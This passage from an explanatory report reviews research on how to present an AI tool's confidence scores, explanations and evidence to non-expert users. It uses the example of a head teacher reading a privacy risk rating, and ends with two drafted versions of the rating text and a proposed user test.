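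|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without help, ten points of overconfidence in the scores lowered participants' accuracy by almost five points. With help, about three-quarters recognised the faulty scores, but their final accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that the scores were too high began to distrust the advice as well, and adopted only 46% of it, compared with 59% in the group with accurate scores, even though the advice was equally good.

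The help did not include a corrected score, so participants who learned that the assistant was overconfident had to work out for themselves how likely an answer scored 80% was to be right. The two groups whose scores averaged 70% gained about 12 points with or without help, which suggests that replacing an inaccurate score helps people more than warning them about it. But the scores were designed to be accurate only on average, so the experiment does not show how much users gain from scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

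### Lower trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported in 2020 that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's reliability without making their decisions more accurate, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Users could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores. The supplier's privacy ratings have the same problem, because a right rating and a wrong one can both have a score of 85%.

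Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a study of health information, although they tested general warnings and not confidence scores. They assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first worked through a set of cards describing risks of language models, with an example conversation for each. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

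People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 for those who had not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26). The researchers had also expected the cards to raise participants' ratings of their confidence in deciding when to use AI, but the averages were 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

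The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and people can decide better without feeling more confident, so unchanged confidence need not be a failure. Reading and rating a list of failures may itself have caused part of the fall in trust, since the comparison group did neither. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew more about AI felt more confident in their decisions after reading the cards than similarly knowledgeable people who had not read them. A general warning under the school's record could therefore make the head teacher uneasy about all five ratings without helping her decide what to do about any of them.

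### Showing reasons and evidence

Giving users a reason might improve their decisions if a number alone doesn't. Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of reasons on high school graduates, who judged whether a model's answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems were right. Each group had 25 people, who each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

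| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The two-sided version led people to accept the fewest wrong answers while still raising acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their data support this only weakly. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error. The people most like the head teacher are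 those who said they could not solve the problem. Among them, the model's full reasoning led to slightly more correct judgements than the two-sided argument (58.9% versus 56.7%).

Users' opinions are a poor guide to what helps them. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the two-sided one in 72%. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between whether people find a reason understandable, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it reflects how the model arrived at its output. For example, "The contract sets no deletion date" could be clear and even true without being what led the model to write "high".

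Evidence from the documents is easier to check than an argument, but users may not act on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit texts that a language model had written about scientific papers. Participants had ordinary source citations for one task. For the other, the software matched each claim in the model's answers with evidence from the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omitted findings. Participants trusted the model less with this detail but did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered. The head teacher could react the same way to a page of evidence for each of five criteria.

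*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four displays of a model's uncertainty, some marking it for the whole answer and others for smaller parts of the answer. Participants' confidence in the answers did not differ significantly between displays, with averages from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale.

Evidence has been more useful to people who know the subject. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, built a system that rates software flaws on the eight CVSS metrics and shows clues from the flaw report beside its reasoning. Security experts in their user study found the evidence useful and practical. In one example, a report describes wrong permissions on synchronised folders, so the attack vector could plausibly be "local", "adjacent" or "network". One missing fact, that the program is a cloud storage client, settles the rating as "network".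 Such a fact is worth showing even to laypeople, who can often find it out even if they cannot judge the rating.

Reasons should also include the location of the evidence. "According to the contract" suggests that evidence exists without showing the head teacher where to find it, so the assessment should cite "contract, section 7". Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. The records don't show whether the other users checked elsewhere.

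### Percentages, frequencies, words and bands

The supplier can present the same privacy rating in several ways. The examples use its 200 checked privacy ratings, where recalibration lowered a score of 85% to 67%.

| Format | What the head teacher would read | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 67% | What the number refers to and how many cases support it |
| Frequency | Of 60 earlier privacy ratings with this score, 39 matched the experts' | That her plan may differ from the earlier ones |
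| Word | Probably right | How probable "probably" is |
| Three bands | Middle band | Where the limits are |
| Range of ratings | Medium or high | Which of the two is more likely |
| Evidence | The contract sets no deletion date | How often such ratings are wrong |

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) examines how people interpret confidence expressed as percentages, category labels and phrases. According to the earlier research it summarizes, people can find precise figures hard to interpret and act on, while phrases are more intuitive but mean different things to different readers.

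Readers differ widely in how they interpret words for probability. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89%, with an average of 42%. For "likely", *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites one study with a mean of 72% and another in which the middle half of the values ran from 55 to 85%. Its table of human meanings uses the midpoint of that range, 70%. The midpoint is useful for comparing models with people, but a head teacher who reads "likely" as 55% gets a very different message from one who reads it as 85%.

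The subject also affects how people interpret words like "likely". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes experiments in which the same expression suggested a higher probability when the consequences were more severe, even if the events were equally common. "Likely" might therefore sound stronger when it describes harm to a pupil than when it describes a late delivery. In a risk assessment, the word can also be ambiguous, because "likely" in "high risk, likely" could refer to either the rating or the harm.

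*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models' readings of probability words with results from 20 studies of people, and found that the models assigned the words higher probabilities than people did. If a model also uses "likely" this way when it writes, readers will take the word to mean a lower probability than the model assigned.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how language models turn probability estimates into words. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 simulated estimates. For each set, the models chose a term for how likely the event was, from a seven-step list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a term for how uncertain the prediction was, from a similar list. The same input usually produced the same word, but the words did not reliably follow the order of the numbers,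 so a model might describe a higher probability with a weaker word than it had used for a lower one. Giving the models the summary figures directly did not solve the problem.

The models did much worse at describing uncertainty than at describing likelihood. The test may explain part of the gap. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 7 percentage points in the most uncertain cases and 1.6 points in the least uncertain. A person might reasonably call all of these predictions "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that used only a few of the seven descriptions.

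A supplier that wants to express confidence in words can have ordinary software, rather than the language model, choose them from a fixed table. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses such a table, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. A table makes the choice of words consistent, but readers still interpret the same word differently, so the number should stay next to the word.

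Grouping the five raw scores in the supplier's case into three bands would lose very little information. If the bands were 70%, 80 to 90%, and 95%, the shares of ratings that were right would be 55%, 69% and 83% respectively. The AUROC would be 0.57, compared with 0.58 for the original five scores. The names of the bands matter more than this small loss. "High confidence" would be a generous label for ratings that are wrong one time in six, and "high risk, low confidence" is easy to misread. With a label such as "check this first", the reader knows what to do.

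None of the experiments described above tested a frequency or a range of ratings, so the case for these formats is based on the information they give. Unlike a percentage alone, "39 of 60" shows that the figure comes from a count, how large that count was and what the tool got right or wrong. A range such as "medium or high" shows the head teacher which other rating to take seriously, but a range that covers all three levels does not help them choose a tutor.

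### Should the user see an untested number?

Many suppliers will have no checked cases, only the 85% that the model wrote. One view is that they should show this score because, as the grading study suggests, it may carry some information about which rating to question first. A head teacher who did not see the number would still form an impression of reliability from the text, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people do this poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiding scores is an option but point out that it gives up the benefits of communicating uncertainty.

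The opposing view is that "85%" looks like a measurement although nobody has measured anything, and the head teacher may act on it as if it were one. Suppose she considers a wrong rating five times as bad as having to make a check. She will then ask for a check only when the score is below 80%, so she won't ask for one at 85%. If ratings with that score are right only 65% of the time, skipping the check is on average 1.75 times as bad as making it (0.35 × 5). Most of Li and colleagues' participants did not notice this kind of error, and she probably won't either. She also can't catch a supplier that adjusts the scores to make its product look better, a risk that Li and colleagues also raise.

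Those who favour showing the confidence score can answer that every group in the city experiment saw one, so the experiment cannot show that participants would have done better without it. Even the group with inflated scores improved on its first choices, although the recommendations alone might have caused the improvement. A supplier could also print "untested" next to the score and let the head teacher decide how much weight to give it.

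The best argument against labelling confidence scores "untested" is that such labels have a poor record. When Li and colleagues told participants that the scores were too high, the participants rejected good advice as well as bad, and their accuracy hardly changed. "Untested" gives the reader even less information, because the true figure could be 60% or 95%. The order of the ratings is the useful part, and a supplier can use it without printing a percentage.

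The case against showing an untested number is stronger when the reader cannot check the rating. The participants in the city experiment could at least look at the photograph, while the head teacher would have little evidence to compare with the 85%. The supplier should still store the scores so that it can test them later. It can also use them to suggest which ratings a person should check first, provided that someone eventually checks all of them. A useless order would then do the school little harm, but if the school skips the ratings at the bottom of the list, it is relying on the untested score again. The case against showing the score would be weaker for a data protection officer, who can read the contract and may want every available hint about where to start.

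### Two versions of the privacy line

A supplier that has compared its tool with a panel could replace "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%" with this text:

> The tool rates the privacy risk as high, and ratings like this one are right about two times in three. Of 60 privacy ratings of earlier school plans with the same score, 39 matched the ratings that data protection officers gave without seeing the tool's. The two-in-three figure is not the chance that pupils' data will leak. The tool based its rating on the contract, which says the tutor stores pupils' chats (section 7). It found no deletion date there, although the supplier's brochure promises to delete chats every summer. A deletion date in the signed contract could lower the risk to medium, and the list of subcontractors, which was missing, could raise new concerns. Because about one such rating in three was wrong, we suggest asking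 your data protection officer before you sign and sending them section 7 and the list of subcontractors once you have it.

The 60 ratings include low, medium and high ones, and are too few to give a separate figure for each level. The text should therefore be no more precise than "about two times in three". With more cases, the supplier could give separate figures, which would matter most for "low".

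A supplier without checked cases could write:

> This tool rates the privacy risk as high, but nobody has compared its ratings of school plans with experts' ratings, so we don't know how often they are right. The rating raises a question to look into. It is not an expert's finding, and it does not measure how likely a data leak is. The tutor stores pupils' chats (contract, section 7), and the tool found no deletion date in the contract, although the supplier's brochure promises to delete chats every summer. A deletion date in the signed contract could lower the risk to medium. The list of subcontractors was missing, and it could raise new concerns. We suggest asking your data protection officer about this rating before you sign, and about the criteria rated "low" as well, because a low rating from an untested tool does not show that the tutor is safe.

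In both versions, the contract reference supports only statements about what the contract contains. A page number cannot prove that a deletion date is missing, so the text presents the missing date as a result of the tool's search. The officer can then look for the date herself.

Some elements of these texts have experimental support, while others are a matter of judgement.

| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
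| A corrected figure instead of 85% | Experiment: Li and colleagues found better decisions with scores that were right on average, in a task about photographs |
| A frequency instead of a percentage | Judgement |
| A short reason | Experiment: for Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot mistakes |
| An argument on the other side | Weak experimental support: the difference that Palod and colleagues found could be due to chance |
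| References to the documents | Mixed: the security experts found evidence useful, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues saw no change in reliance |
| No number from an untested tool | Judgement, since the city experiment had no group without a score |
| The note that the figure is not the chance of a leak | Judgement |
| What would change the rating | Judgement |
| When to ask an expert | Judgement, partly based on how badly participants did when they overrode the model in the exam questions |

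A supplier could test the two versions by showing them to head teachers, including some ratings that experts know to be wrong. It should measure how often they accept the wrong ratings as right, how far they trust the tool, and what they would do next, and report the three results separately. To detect a fall from 54% to 47% in the share of wrong ratings accepted, about the difference in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the supplier would need roughly 800 judgements of wrong ratings for each version. That is 200 head teachers per version if each judges four wrong ratings, and somewhat more if some head teachers tend to accept more wrong ratings than others.
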